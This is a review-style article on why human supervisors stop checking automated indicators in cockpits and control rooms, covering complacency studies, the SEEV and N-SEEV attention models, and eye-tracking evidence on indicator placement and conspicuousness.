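# Display placement and conspicuous cues as ways to make people check automated indicators

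## Why people stop checking automated indicators

Many jobs now involve watching a machine do a task and stepping in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, and air traffic controllers work with software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. They follow the machine's work through automated indicators, which are display elements that show the state or output of an automated task. Examples include a warning light driven by an automatic fault detector and the line of cockpit text that shows which autopilot mode is active.

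People who supervise automation often miss its rare failures, even though the evidence is on a display in front of them. Designers have tried to prevent this by moving the indicator closer to where the person already looks, projecting it over the forward view, placing it beside related data, or making its changes flash or move. Whether any of these changes helps depends on why the person missed the failure.

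### What a look costs

People see sharply only in a small region around the point they are looking at, about two degrees across, or roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. An item's eccentricity is the angle between it and that point. People can notice a flash or a sudden movement at a large eccentricity, but they can seldom read a needle or a short text label there, so they have to move their eyes to read most indicators.

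Supervisors therefore sample, which means they look at a source of information from time to time to learn its current state. Each sample takes the time needed to move the eyes, read the indicator and look back, and during that time the supervisor isn't watching other tasks.

Researchers use eye trackers to measure percent dwell time, the share of total time that a person's eyes rest on one area of interest in a scene. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed eye recordings of students who did three computer tasks at once. The students held a drifting target inside a square with a joystick, changed radio frequencies when they heard spoken messages, and watched four gauges with the help of an automatic warning light, which was right in 28 of its 40 warnings. When the joystick task was made harder, the students looked less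 at the gauges. Their eyes became less likely to leave the joystick task, but about as likely as before to leave the gauges. The harder task therefore seems to have reduced checking mainly by keeping the students' eyes on the joystick task.

Percent dwell time does not show how often people look at an indicator. A figure of 10% over an hour could mean a one-second glance every ten seconds, or a single six-minute stare followed by 54 minutes without looking. Someone who glanced every ten seconds would catch nearly any fault, but someone who looked only once would miss most of them. Cui and colleagues examined the order of glances because total time on each area does not show how people move between areas.

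### Misses under steady automation

Researchers call it complacency when a supervisor checks automation less often than an appropriate standard requires and therefore misses failures or notices them late. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the idea an empirical basis. In the experiment, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

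The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed low or high throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants in the constant group detected 33% of the automation's failures, compared with 82% in the variable group. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. Some of the constant group had a routine with low reliability throughout, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Consistency seems to matter too, perhaps because people have a reason to keep checking a routine whose reliability changes.

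When Parasuraman and colleagues also had participants do the monitoring task on its own, they detected nearly every malfunction, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Participants could therefore read the gauges and recognize a malfunction, but they missed failures when they had other tasks to do.

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) complicates the single-task result a little. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with no other task. They had to judge each significant change the autopilot made, and the changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, they responded more slowly and had explored the display less in the four seconds before the change, when nothing on the screen prompted them to look. The sample was small, and a slow response is a milder failure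 than a miss. Still, supervisors with little to do can look at a display less even when no other task competes for their attention.

The 1993 experiment measured detection, which leaves open whether people had failed to look. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed scheme in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes. With an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft, the controllers performed better and reported less mental workload, as long as the aid worked properly. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. Eye recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it, which is consistent with reduced checking.

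In this study, controllers could check the aid against the raw radar data. People can read an automated aid's output carefully and still fail to check it, because they neglect the source that would contradict it. The link between looking at the radar less and missing more is a correlation, since nobody assigned the controllers to look less. But the pattern is what one would expect if having the aid led controllers to check less.

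Experience did not protect these controllers. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in both novices and experts when manual tasks competed with the automated one, and simple practice did not remove it. These findings are a good part of the case for changing the display instead of relying on people to try harder.

Better automation does not solve the problem. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people watch three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made exactly two errors, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the missed target, while 67% caught the false alarm. Those who detected the failures had looked at the central sensor feed more often and for longer. Trust rose among people who did not notice the errors and fell among those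 who did. This suggests a loop that supervisors would find hard to break on their own, because those who miss a failure believe the automation was right.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to how researchers interpreted results like these. A person with several tasks cannot look at everything at once, so even someone who divides their looks as well as possible will miss some failures. If the automation almost never fails, looking at it rarely may be sensible, in which case a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher must say how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often than that.

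Suppose a gauge goes wrong about once an hour, the fault stays visible for ten seconds, and each look takes one second away from the main task. A supervisor who looks every ten seconds will catch every fault, but will spend six minutes an hour on 360 looks. A supervisor who looks every thirty seconds will spend only two minutes an hour and catch about a third of the faults. Which supervisor is doing the job properly depends not only on the detection rate but also on how much harm a missed fault does and how valuable the extra four minutes on the main task are.

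Moray also thought the word "complacency" did harm, because it puts the blame on the operator. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

The objection weakens the 1993 result but doesn't refute it. People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of failures while doing the same set of tasks, so a much higher rate was possible. A full comparison would also need to measure whether any extra checking worsened their tracking and fuel management, and by how much.

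One attempt to supply the missing standard is *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then finds the one with the lowest penalty. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others by this measure, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less so.

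The model also complicated the simplest reading of Moray, because its best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Common sense suggests that people should check a more reliable machine less often. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, gave 96 people three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The participants looked at all three about equally, and they were worse at detecting failures when the workload was high. By the common-sense standard, they looked too little at the worst display or too much at the best one. But if the best strategy does not depend on reliability, as in the sampling model, their even looking is no evidence of a mistake. Researchers have not agreed on which standard to use, so the same eye movements can count as complacent or not.

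A designer can make some progress without that agreement. In the invented example, if moving the gauge to a better position cuts the time per look from one second to half a second, looking every ten seconds takes three minutes an hour instead of six. More frequent checking then becomes more worthwhile for a careful supervisor and less demanding for a careless one. This is why the SEEV model, which predicts where people look, includes the effort of moving the eyes, head or attention to a source as one of its four factors.

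### Not looking and not noticing

People who look at a failed indicator often see that it has failed, but they can also look directly at a change and not notice it. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected event because attention is engaged elsewhere.

In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) used an eye tracker to distinguish warnings that people missed without looking at them from warnings they looked at but still missed. They trained 26 postgraduate students to recognise eight types of warning, then had them watch a 50-minute recording of a radar screen in a simulated air traffic task. The students' main task was to count aircraft as they entered the airspace, took off and landed. They also had to record every text warning they saw. During the recording, 189 of these warnings appeared one at a time in a separate area, for ten seconds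 each.

The students did not look at the warning on 328 occasions, and on another 109 they looked but did not record it. So they never looked at about three quarters of the warnings they failed to record. They also recorded the wrong type 95 times, which is a separate problem of understanding.

The 109 cases are troubling because anyone who judged the students by dwell time alone would have counted them as successful checks. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between these warnings and the correctly recorded ones in how often or how long the students' eyes stopped on them, although the timing of the first look was less consistent for the 109.

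The study is stronger evidence that both failures happen than of how often each one does. The three-to-one ratio probably does not carry over to a cockpit or a control room, because the participants were students and a warning came every 16 seconds on average, far more often than a good autopilot fails. Some of the 109 may also have been warnings that a student noticed but forgot or did not get round to recording.

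Making a gauge easier to check can help only when the problem is that people don't look at it. If a supervisor skips the gauge because it sits far from the main task, moving it closer makes each check easier and should lead to more checks. The 1993 experiment offers some support for this, since people caught nearly every problem on the same gauges once they had nothing else to watch. It doesn't prove that moving a gauge closer would work, because removing the other tasks freed people's attention as well as their eyes.

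Moving an indicator closer to a supervisor's line of sight does not help if the supervisor is already looking at it. That person needs the change to be more conspicuous, or needs fewer demands on their attention. In practice, a busy supervisor is likely both to look too rarely and to miss changes while looking. Work on visual search, which *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* takes as its starting point, has found that dividing attention makes people more likely to miss a target they have looked at directly. A second task can therefore reduce both the number of looks and the chance that each look detects a failure. Moving an indicator into the line of sight may then increase dwell time without increasing the number of failures detected.

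## How the SEEV model predicts where people look

The SEEV model roughly predicts how many more looks an indicator will get if a designer moves it, and which other parts of the display will get fewer. Designers can use it before they build the new display. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues put the model together in the early 2000s from older work on how people watch instruments.

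### Senders' dials

The oldest part of the model comes from John Senders. In the 1950s and 1960s he asked people to watch four or six dials and press a switch whenever a pointer crossed a set angle. The pointers moved unpredictably, some slowly and some fast. Senders described each pointer by its bandwidth, the highest frequency in the signal that drives it, in cycles per second (hertz). A pointer with a high bandwidth moves quickly and crosses the set angle often.

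Senders then applied the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from communications engineering. Reconstructing a signal from separate samples requires sampling it at a rate at least twice its highest frequency. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 hertz therefore needs about one look a second, while one look every 17 seconds is enough at 0.03 hertz. If people watch dials the way an engineer would sample a signal, how often they look at each dial should increase linearly with its bandwidth.

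The rate at which people glanced at a dial rose almost in a straight line with the bandwidth of its signal, but much less steeply than the sampling theorem requires. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) recount in *Expectancy or Salience?* that each extra hertz added about 0.64 glances a second, whereas the theorem requires two. A 2018 replication with a modern eye tracker found 0.61. People looked at fast dials less often than the theorem requires and at slow dials more often. Senders later suggested that someone who can see both a pointer's position and its speed needs only half as many looks. Neville Moray thought people return to slow dials too often because they forget what they read there.

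Senders' dials were all equally important, unlike the instruments in a cockpit. Other engineers addressed this over the next decade or so. In 1966 Jaime Carbonell added a penalty for missing a signal, and in 1970 Thomas Sheridan added a reward for up-to-date information. Later work added a penalty for each look.

Those additions matter a great deal for automated indicators. If a machine fails once a month, the light that signals the failure has a bandwidth of almost zero, and a supervisor who followed bandwidth alone would hardly ever look at it. Any good reason to check it has to come from the harm a missed failure would do.

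### The formula and its weights

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built SEEV into MIDAS, a program that simulates a person at work in a cockpit or similar workplace. They write the model as a sum:

P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

P(AOI) stands for the probability that the eyes go to a particular area of interest. The capital letters describe the display and the situation:

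- Salience (S) is how strongly an item stands out from its surroundings.
- Effort (EF) is the cost of moving the eyes, head or attention to the area.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often the viewer expects to see something new there. Modellers nearly always estimate it from bandwidth.
- Value (V) is the importance of the task that the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

The small letters are weights, which set how strongly each property steers the viewer's eyes. Effort is the only term with a minus sign.

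MIDAS automatically calculates effort as the angle between an area and the current point of gaze, divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. The analyst rates expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, which the program converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1. Salience applies to events, not displays, so a navigation display has none until it flashes a warning. Its scale runs from 1, for a change that adds no brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. Since the other terms cannot exceed 1, a flashing alert can outweigh all of them until the simulated pilot has looked at it.

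Expectancy can be low even for an instrument that moves constantly. During a steady descent, the altimeter keeps moving, but at a rate the pilot already knows, so Gore and colleagues count its bandwidth as zero. A pilot supervising an autopilot that holds a steady descent therefore expects to learn nothing from the readings.

Their worked example for value has two tasks. Avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and keeping speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.50. The main flight instruments have no relevance to avoiding a collision and a relevance of 0.4 to keeping speed and heading, so their value is 0.08. Doubling that relevance would raise their value only to 0.16, because the task has low importance. Making an indicator more informative may likewise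 add little to its value if supervisors don't think that checking the automation is an important part of their job.

*Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010) lists settings for each instrument in an automated airliner on approach. The flight mode annunciator, the text field that shows which autopilot and autothrottle modes are active, has a value of 0.1, a bandwidth of 0.1 and 6% of dwell time. The attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, has a value of 0.6, a bandwidth of 0.8 and 25% of dwell time. The panel on which pilots select the autopilot modes has twice the annunciator's value and the same bandwidth, but only 4% of dwell time. Position probably explains why the annunciator gets more, since on a modern Boeing it sits just above the attitude indicator.

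Wickens and colleagues regarded expectancy and value as good reasons to look somewhere, and salience and effort as influences that can draw the eyes away from where they should be. One possible answer to Moray's question about how often a supervisor should look is therefore to calculate where the eyes would go from expectancy and value alone, and treat the result as the standard. This standard is debatable because looking at a distant display takes time away from other tasks, and a sensible supervisor would take that into account.

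Another published version of the model multiplies expectancy by value:

P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + (ex × EX) × (v × V)

Both versions predict many looks at an area that is busy and important, so ordinary flight instruments are a poor way to tell the two apart. Their predictions differ for an important indicator that almost never changes. In the sum, the indicator's importance still draws looks when the viewer expects nothing new, whereas in the product, an expectancy near zero cancels nearly all of the effect of that importance. Failure indicators on reliable automation are this sort of display, so a designer who picks one formula has already assumed a good deal about whether people will check them.

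### Turning scores into shares

The formula gives each area a score. The simplest way to convert the scores into shares of looking is to divide each one by the total for all areas. In a simulation, each area's share is then the probability that the eyes move there next. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, describe SEEV in this way, as four influences on attention combined with a probabilistic choice.

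In an invented example, an indicator has a salience of 0.2, an effort of 0.8, an expectancy of 0.1 and a value of 0.6. Every weight is 1, and all the other areas together score 3.0. The designer can either move the indicator closer, which cuts effort to 0.2, or leave it in place and raise its salience to 0.6.

| Design | Score | Indicator's share | Share left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
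| Original | 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.1 | 0.1 / 3.1 = 3% | 97% |
| Moved closer | 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.7 / 3.7 = 19% | 81% |
| More salient | 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 3.5 = 14% | 86% |

Over an hour, the move increases the time spent looking at the indicator from about two minutes to more than eleven, and the extra nine minutes are taken from other areas. If the main task accounts for half of the 3.0, its share drops from 48% to 41%, or from about 29 minutes to 24. The shares always add up to 100%, so the model cannot represent a redesign that gives one area more looking time without taking it from another. But a move can make each look quicker, as in the earlier gauge example.

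The example doesn't show that moving an indicator works better than making it stand out. The move changed its term by 0.6 and the highlighting changed its term by 0.4, and the example gave both terms the same weight. If the weight on effort were halved, the original indicator would start at 14% and the move would take it to 21%, a gain of 7 percentage points instead of 16.

The size of the move matters too. On the MIDAS scale, an effort of 0.8 is an angle of 72 degrees and an effort of 0.2 is 18 degrees, so this indicator moved from a side or overhead panel to somewhere near the main display. If it had moved from 20 degrees away to 5 degrees, its share would have risen only from about 18% to 22%. By this estimate, rearranging instruments already on the main panel should have little effect on where people look.

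The multiplied version gives very different results with the same numbers. The original indicator scores −0.54. A probability can't be negative, so a modeller would have to treat the score as zero or rescale everything. After the move, the indicator scores 0.06, or 2% of looking. In this version, an indicator with so little expectancy gets few looks wherever the designer puts it.

### From looking to noticing

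How a supervisor divides attention among displays doesn't show whether they will catch a particular failure. An extension called N-SEEV (the N is for noticing) predicts how soon, if ever, someone notices a given event. *N-SEEV* (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) lists the model's three outputs: the division of attention among displays, the chance that the eyes move between any two of them, and the number of eye movements needed to reach a new signal.

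The simulation starts with ordinary SEEV scanning, in which the eyes move around the cockpit according to the scores. The modeller then makes an event appear somewhere, such as a caution light or a vehicle on the runway, and gives it its own salience, expectancy and value. The event is more likely to draw the next eye movement if it stands out and is close to where the eyes are. The simulation counts the eye movements until the eyes land on the event.

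A single run gives little information about noticing time, because the eyes could have been anywhere when the event began. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) therefore ran each scenario 1,000 times in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* to get a distribution of noticing times. They assumed two fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second and counted the event as missed if the eyes had not reached it within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rate is the share of runs in which the event was missed.

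A simplified version of this calculation assumes that each fixation is independent of the one before, that the event does nothing to attract the eyes, and that everyone who looks at the failed indicator sees the failure. At two fixations a second, a person has 15 chances to look in 7.5 seconds and misses the failure only by looking elsewhere all 15 times. The original indicator gets 3.2% of fixations, so the chance of a miss is 0.968 to the 15th power, or about 61%. Moving the indicator reduces the chance to 0.811 to the 15th power, or about 4%. Raising its salience instead of moving it gives about 10%.

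The drop in the miss rate from 61% to 4% depends heavily on the assumptions. If only half of all looks at the failed indicator reveal the failure, the moved indicator still has a miss rate of about 23%. The students in Li and colleagues' study did sometimes look without noticing a failure, but much less than half the time.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because people tend to stay with a task for a while before they look away. If the eyes stayed in each place for two seconds, 7.5 seconds would allow only about four separate choices, and the miss rates would be 88% before the move and 43% after it. Both calculations use the same share of looking and differ only in the length of each stay.

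The 7.5-second limit is also weakly supported. Wickens and colleagues concede that there was "no firm basis" for it except that it best matched data from an earlier laboratory experiment on changes in a simulated mode annunciator and from the missed flight events on which they then tested the model. Raising the limit to 15 seconds would lower the original indicator's miss rate in the simplified calculation from 61% to 37%. For a real indicator, the right limit depends on how long the failure stays visible and how soon it does harm.

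The full simulation can also be used to compare the effects of position and appearance. In the 2010 NASA work, Gore and colleagues placed the same dull event, a pale yellow patch that turned pale blue, in several parts of a simulated cockpit. The predicted miss rate was 57% low down among the data-entry and message displays, and 22% on the attitude indicator. Making the event on the attitude indicator amber lowered the predicted rate only to 18%, and red did no better. But when something in the same place disappeared, the predicted miss rate was 60%. If that is right, a designer who shows that the autopilot has disengaged by removing a label could lose all the benefit of putting that label in the best spot on the panel.

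Those are outputs of the simulation, and nobody measured them in pilots. Gore and colleagues also simulated giving the pilot an extra display, an electronic flight bag, which holds charts and documents. Predicted misses rose from 44% to 51% for events outside the window and by 7 to 9 percentage points for events low on the panel. The simulated pilot looked less at everything else because of the flight bag, much as with the moved indicator in the invented example.

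They also tried to model the effect of mental workload. In a scenario where the pilot had to keep clear of other aircraft and deal with a failed engine, they halved the region around the gaze from which an event could attract the eyes. Predicted misses of outside events rose from 64% to 83%. This is the closest the model comes to representing the supervisor who is too preoccupied to notice, but it still covers only where the eyes go, because N-SEEV counts an event as noticed once the simulated eyes land on it.

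### What the good fits test

SEEV is well regarded largely because it reproduces pilots' eye movements closely. Wickens, Goh and colleagues (2003), in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, had 12 instrument-rated pilots fly a simulator while they watched for other aircraft and read back messages. Information about traffic and flight settings came by voice, on a display, or both. The researchers applied a model from an earlier experiment, and it accounted for 94% of the variance in where the pilots looked. In a second experiment, it accounted for 90%.

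These figures are impressive, especially because the model came from other data. But it was an "expected value" model, which included only expectancy and value. Wickens and colleagues left out salience and effort because they expected both to have little influence on well-trained pilots. So the best-known fits in support of SEEV do not test the two terms that a designer changes by moving an indicator or making it flash.

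Expectancy and value explain 94% of the variance, but effort may still affect where pilots look. Cockpit designers have long put the busiest and most important instruments in the middle of the panel, so the areas with the highest expected value are also the easiest to reach. A model without effort will therefore fit well even if effort matters. Experienced pilots may look where they need to whatever the layout, but this result doesn't establish that, so it doesn't rule out benefits from redesign. To separate the effect of effort from that of expected value, a researcher has to move the instruments.

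The fit is lower in a highly automated cockpit. Wickens and colleagues report that SEEV predicted 75% of the variance in percent dwell time in a Boeing 747 simulator. *NT-SEEV*, a 2009 symposium paper by Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, gives the result as a correlation of 0.85, or 72% of the variance. The fit is still good, but about a quarter of the variance is unexplained in the cockpit where the work is most like supervising automation.

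A model that explains most of the variance can also make large errors about the indicators that matter here. Suppose pilots divide their looking among five areas as 48%, 27%, 15%, 9% and 1%, and a model predicts 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%. The model explains about 99% of the variance but overstates looking at the last area threefold. If that area shows whether the autopilot has failed, a designer who relies on the model will greatly overestimate how much pilots look at it.

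The NASA settings for the approach cover 15 areas, each with its own value and bandwidth, so 30 numbers account for 15 shares of looking. Many of the numbers are zero, and modellers don't choose them freely, but they still have a lot of room to adjust them. For their tests on missed events, Wickens and colleagues set both value and bandwidth to 0.7 for the attitude indicator and 0.3 for the view outside. These settings made the simulation divide looking time as real pilots had in earlier flights. That is a reasonable way to prepare a simulation, but the resulting match in scanning can't count as evidence for the model.

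Gore and colleagues defend SEEV on this point by comparing it with the older method in MIDAS, where an analyst typed in the probability of looking at each display in each phase of flight. That method requires new probabilities whenever the task or the cockpit changes, and often requires eye recordings first. SEEV at least derives the probabilities from properties of the display and the task, so an error in one setting is easier to find and argue about. This seems a good reason to use SEEV over a table of guesses, but it does not make the weights correct for a new layout.

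*Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2011) gives better evidence on the terms that matter for redesign, because it tested the model against an alert-detection experiment that varied distance and conspicuousness. The model predicted how misses and response times changed with the alert's eccentricity, the similarity of its colour to its surroundings, and moving clutter. It also predicted scanning in a simulated cockpit. Either the modeller or an expert on the task had chosen the settings. However, effort in SEEV concerns the decision to check an indicator that gives no alert, which is different from detecting an alert. In 2010, the NASA team listed the separate effect of effort as a topic for future research.

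Researchers have since applied SEEV outside aviation, to driving and to simulated medical emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Steelman and McCarley conclude from tests in single-task and multi-task monitoring that the models predict performance well enough to guide display layout. They present the models as a way to narrow down the possible layouts before testing, a more modest use than predicting the exact share of looks that one indicator will get.

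### Expectancy or salience

A second problem with bandwidth, which goes back to Senders, is that it confounds expectancy with salience. People may look more often at a fast dial because they have learned to expect new information from it, or because the pointer's movement catches their eye.

Senders thought he had ruled out the second explanation by setting the dials well apart and using thin pointers, so that people could not read them from the corner of the eye. His own earlier work gave some reason to doubt this. In 1955 he and colleagues had found that people could distinguish pointer positions 45 degrees apart almost perfectly, even when the dial was as much as 40 degrees from the line of sight.

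Eisma and colleagues tested the two explanations by blocking peripheral vision. In their experiment, 33 students watched six dials in one-minute videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed its limit. The pointers' movements had bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz. Each student watched seven videos in full view and the same seven through a round window that followed their gaze. The window was 8.3 degrees across, slightly larger than one dial, and everything outside it was grey.

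Each extra hertz of bandwidth added 0.47 glances per second in full view, but only 0.095, about a fifth as many, through the window, which removed peripheral vision. It added 33.6 percentage points of looking time in full view and 13.9 through the window. In full view, the students were more likely to look at a dial while its pointer was moving fast, but this tendency disappeared with the window. They caught 47% of the crossings in full view and 31% through the window.

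Much of what modellers have been calling expectancy was therefore probably salience, at least in this task. Even the relation that remained may not be purely expectancy, because students tended to keep watching a pointer that was close to its limit, which they could do without having learned how often each dial changed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the students had only one minute with each arrangement of dials, whereas Senders gave his participants up to 30 hours of practice. The students were still learning during that minute: through the window, the slope relating looking time to bandwidth rose from 10.0 points per hertz in the first 15 seconds to 16.3 in the last 15. A pilot with thousands of hours in one cockpit has had far more time to form expectations. Second, the window hid the dials themselves as well as their movement, so students had to aim their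 eyes at places where they could see nothing. Some of the drop may come from that, and students did stay longer on each dial when they used the window.

The result still matters for automated indicators, many of which don't move. A mode label or an unlit warning light gives peripheral vision nothing to detect until it changes, and perhaps little even then. If a modeller estimates the weight on expectancy from moving dials, that weight includes attention drawn by motion, and the model will predict too many looks when it is applied to a label that doesn't move.

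Eisma and colleagues also varied the layout, so their experiment is one of the more direct tests of effort. The easiest layout had the two fastest dials in the middle of the screen, and the hardest had them at the edges with the two slowest in the middle. People's glances followed bandwidth much better when the fastest dials were close together. With the dials in full view, each extra hertz of bandwidth brought 0.83 extra glances a second in the easiest layout and 0.21 in the hardest.

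The slowest dial, at 0.03 hertz, is the most like an automated indicator. According to the lines they fitted to each layout, the same dial would get about 10 glances a minute at the edge of the screen and about 18 in the middle. With the window, it would get 10 at the edge and 14 in the middle, so the extra glances in the middle do not all depend on seeing the pointer move from afar.

Putting the slow dial in the middle leaves fewer glances for the dial it displaces, as the model predicts. The fastest dial, which crossed its limit most often, would get about 33 glances a minute in the middle and only 23 at the edge. These estimates come from straight lines fitted to six dials, and all the dials changed places at once. The eyes also tend to pass through the middle when moving from one side to the other, so some of the slow dial's extra glances may have been stops along the way rather than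 deliberate checks.

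## Moving an indicator closer to the main task

In the SEEV model, people look less often at things that are farther away, so the model predicts that they will check an indicator more often if a designer moves it nearer to their main task. Eye-tracking experiments mostly support this. It is much less certain that people then catch more of the automation's failures, and three small experiments from 1997 give reasons to doubt it.

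### How the cost grows with distance

Looking at something takes more effort when more of the body has to move. In *Information Access Effort*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) describe how they expected effort to increase with an item's angle from where a person is looking, based on earlier research. Within about 3 degrees, people can take in the item without moving their eyes. From there to about 20 or 25 degrees, they need an eye movement, which takes little effort, although a long one takes more than a short one. Beyond that, they have to turn their heads and eventually their bodies, and the effort rises more steeply.

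On a screen 60 centimetres away, 3 degrees is about 3 centimetres and 25 degrees is about 28 centimetres. Someone who works at the centre of an ordinary desktop monitor can therefore read nearly all of it without turning their head. A second monitor or a panel at the side of a cockpit is often further out.

*Positioning Monocular Optical See Through Head Worn Displays in Glasses* (2025) gives similar limits. People look at targets less than 25 degrees away mostly by moving their eyes. Between 25 and 50 degrees they move both their eyes and head, and beyond 50 they also turn their trunk. The eyes can rotate about 50 degrees to either side but rarely go past 30. These boundaries are not sharp. In *No robust evidence for an effect of head-movement propensity on central bias*, a 2025 experiment with 30 people, most participants moved their heads slightly even for targets 5 degrees away, the smallest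 distance tested.

The effort term in the MIDAS simulation grows in direct proportion to the angle, so moving an indicator from 40 degrees to 20 saves as much effort as moving it from 20 degrees to zero. If turning the head takes extra effort, however, the move from 40 to 20 should add more looks than the move from 20 to zero, because it spares the supervisor a head movement.

Cockpit guidance sets limits by angle. In material compiled by the US Department of Transportation (2013), messages that may need the crew's immediate attention belong in the forward field of view. Some status messages may sit as far out as 35 degrees if they come with a distinctive sound or with a master warning light within 15 degrees, and if pilots have evaluated the arrangement. The sound or light prompts pilots to look at these outlying messages, so the rule doesn't depend on pilots choosing to check them.

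### Required looks and optional looks

Warden and colleagues measured how much distance impaired performance in 26 students wearing a HoloLens 2, a headset that draws virtual images over the real surroundings. The students watched the left edge of a virtual screen until a two-digit number appeared 2, 16, 32 or 50 degrees to the right. In one task they judged whether the number was above or below 45. In a harder task they judged whether the difference between that number and another at the left edge was above or below 37. At 50 degrees the number was outside the headset's initial field of view, so they had to turn their heads to see it.

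Distance had no significant overall effect on speed or accuracy in either task. Errors increased between 2 and 16 degrees, though only just significantly, and did not keep rising after that. Warden and colleagues think that at 16 degrees the students relied on an eye movement that did not always bring the number into sharp view, whereas at 32 degrees they turned their heads and saw it properly. A 2023 journal paper with the same main title reports three more experiments, which added a flat screen and vertical distances and also found no loss of performance with distance.

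The results differ when people have to relate information in two places. In *Information Access Costs with a Wide-Angle Desktop Display*, Poole, Warden and colleagues (2023) showed people a pair of grid coordinates in one place and a map in another, and asked whether the coordinates fell inside a marked zone. As the separation grew from 16 to 128 degrees, response time rose linearly, while errors did not change. In *Information Access Costs With an Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Display*, Poole, Warden and colleagues (2025) found a considerably larger effect on response time when people did the same kind of task with a headset. Head movements with the headset hurt performance more from about 32 degrees.

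Checking automation is often more like the map task than like reading a single number. A controller who doubts a conflict warning has to compare it with the positions of two aircraft on the radar. For that kind of check, the warning's distance from the radar data may matter more than its distance from the controller's main task.

All these experiments required people to look, but a supervisor can choose not to. Luo and Franchak (2025) studied that choice by recording people's eye, head and body movements as they gathered information from models placed at different angles. People looked frequently at models they could see with a small eye movement, and less often at those that required them to move their head and body.

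People may avoid looking at an indicator even when the look takes almost no time. Warden and colleagues suggest that people avoid head movements because of the physical effort rather than the delay. Their example is a driver who glances at the mirror and changes lanes without turning to check the blind spot. If they are right, a designer who times how long operators take to read a distant indicator on request will underestimate how much its position discourages checking.

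People also rely on memory instead of looking. Warden and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Gray and Fu in which people doing a simulated programming task used imperfect memory when a mouse click or an eye movement would have given them the right information. This habit is a particular problem with automation. A pilot who remembers setting the autopilot to one mode has little reason to read the mode display, but that memory is wrong if the autopilot has since changed mode by itself.

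### Fast dials in the middle

An indicator's position affects how people look at it, even on a screen they can scan without moving their heads. In *Visual sampling processes revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated Senders' six-dial experiment, testing 86 students and varying the arrangement of the dials. The students rested their heads on a support and watched seven 90-second videos, pressing the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its limit. Neighbouring dials were about 10.5 degrees apart. For each layout, the researchers calculated how far a perfect observer's eyes would have to travel, and the worst layout required 45% more travel than the best.

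The students' glances followed bandwidth most closely when the fast dials were in the middle. In the layout with the least eye travel, students made 1.00 more glances per second for each extra hertz of bandwidth, compared with 0.44 in the layout with the most eye travel, where the fast dials sat in the corners. The increase of 1.00 matches what the sampling theorem requires of a viewer who can see a pointer's speed as well as its position.

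In the layouts in between, the slope did not change consistently with eye travel. It was 0.38 in the layout that ranked fifth for eye travel and 0.66 in the one that ranked sixth. Total travel is evidently a rough measure of effort, or else something besides effort affected the slope, such as the general tendency to look at the middle of a screen.

The students glanced at the slowest dial, the one most like an automated indicator, about 8 times a minute when it was in a corner and 15 times a minute when it was in the middle. Glances at the fastest dial fell from 33 a minute to 26 in the same swap. The analysis excluded cases in which the eyes only passed over a dial on the way to another, so those can't explain the increase for the slowest dial.

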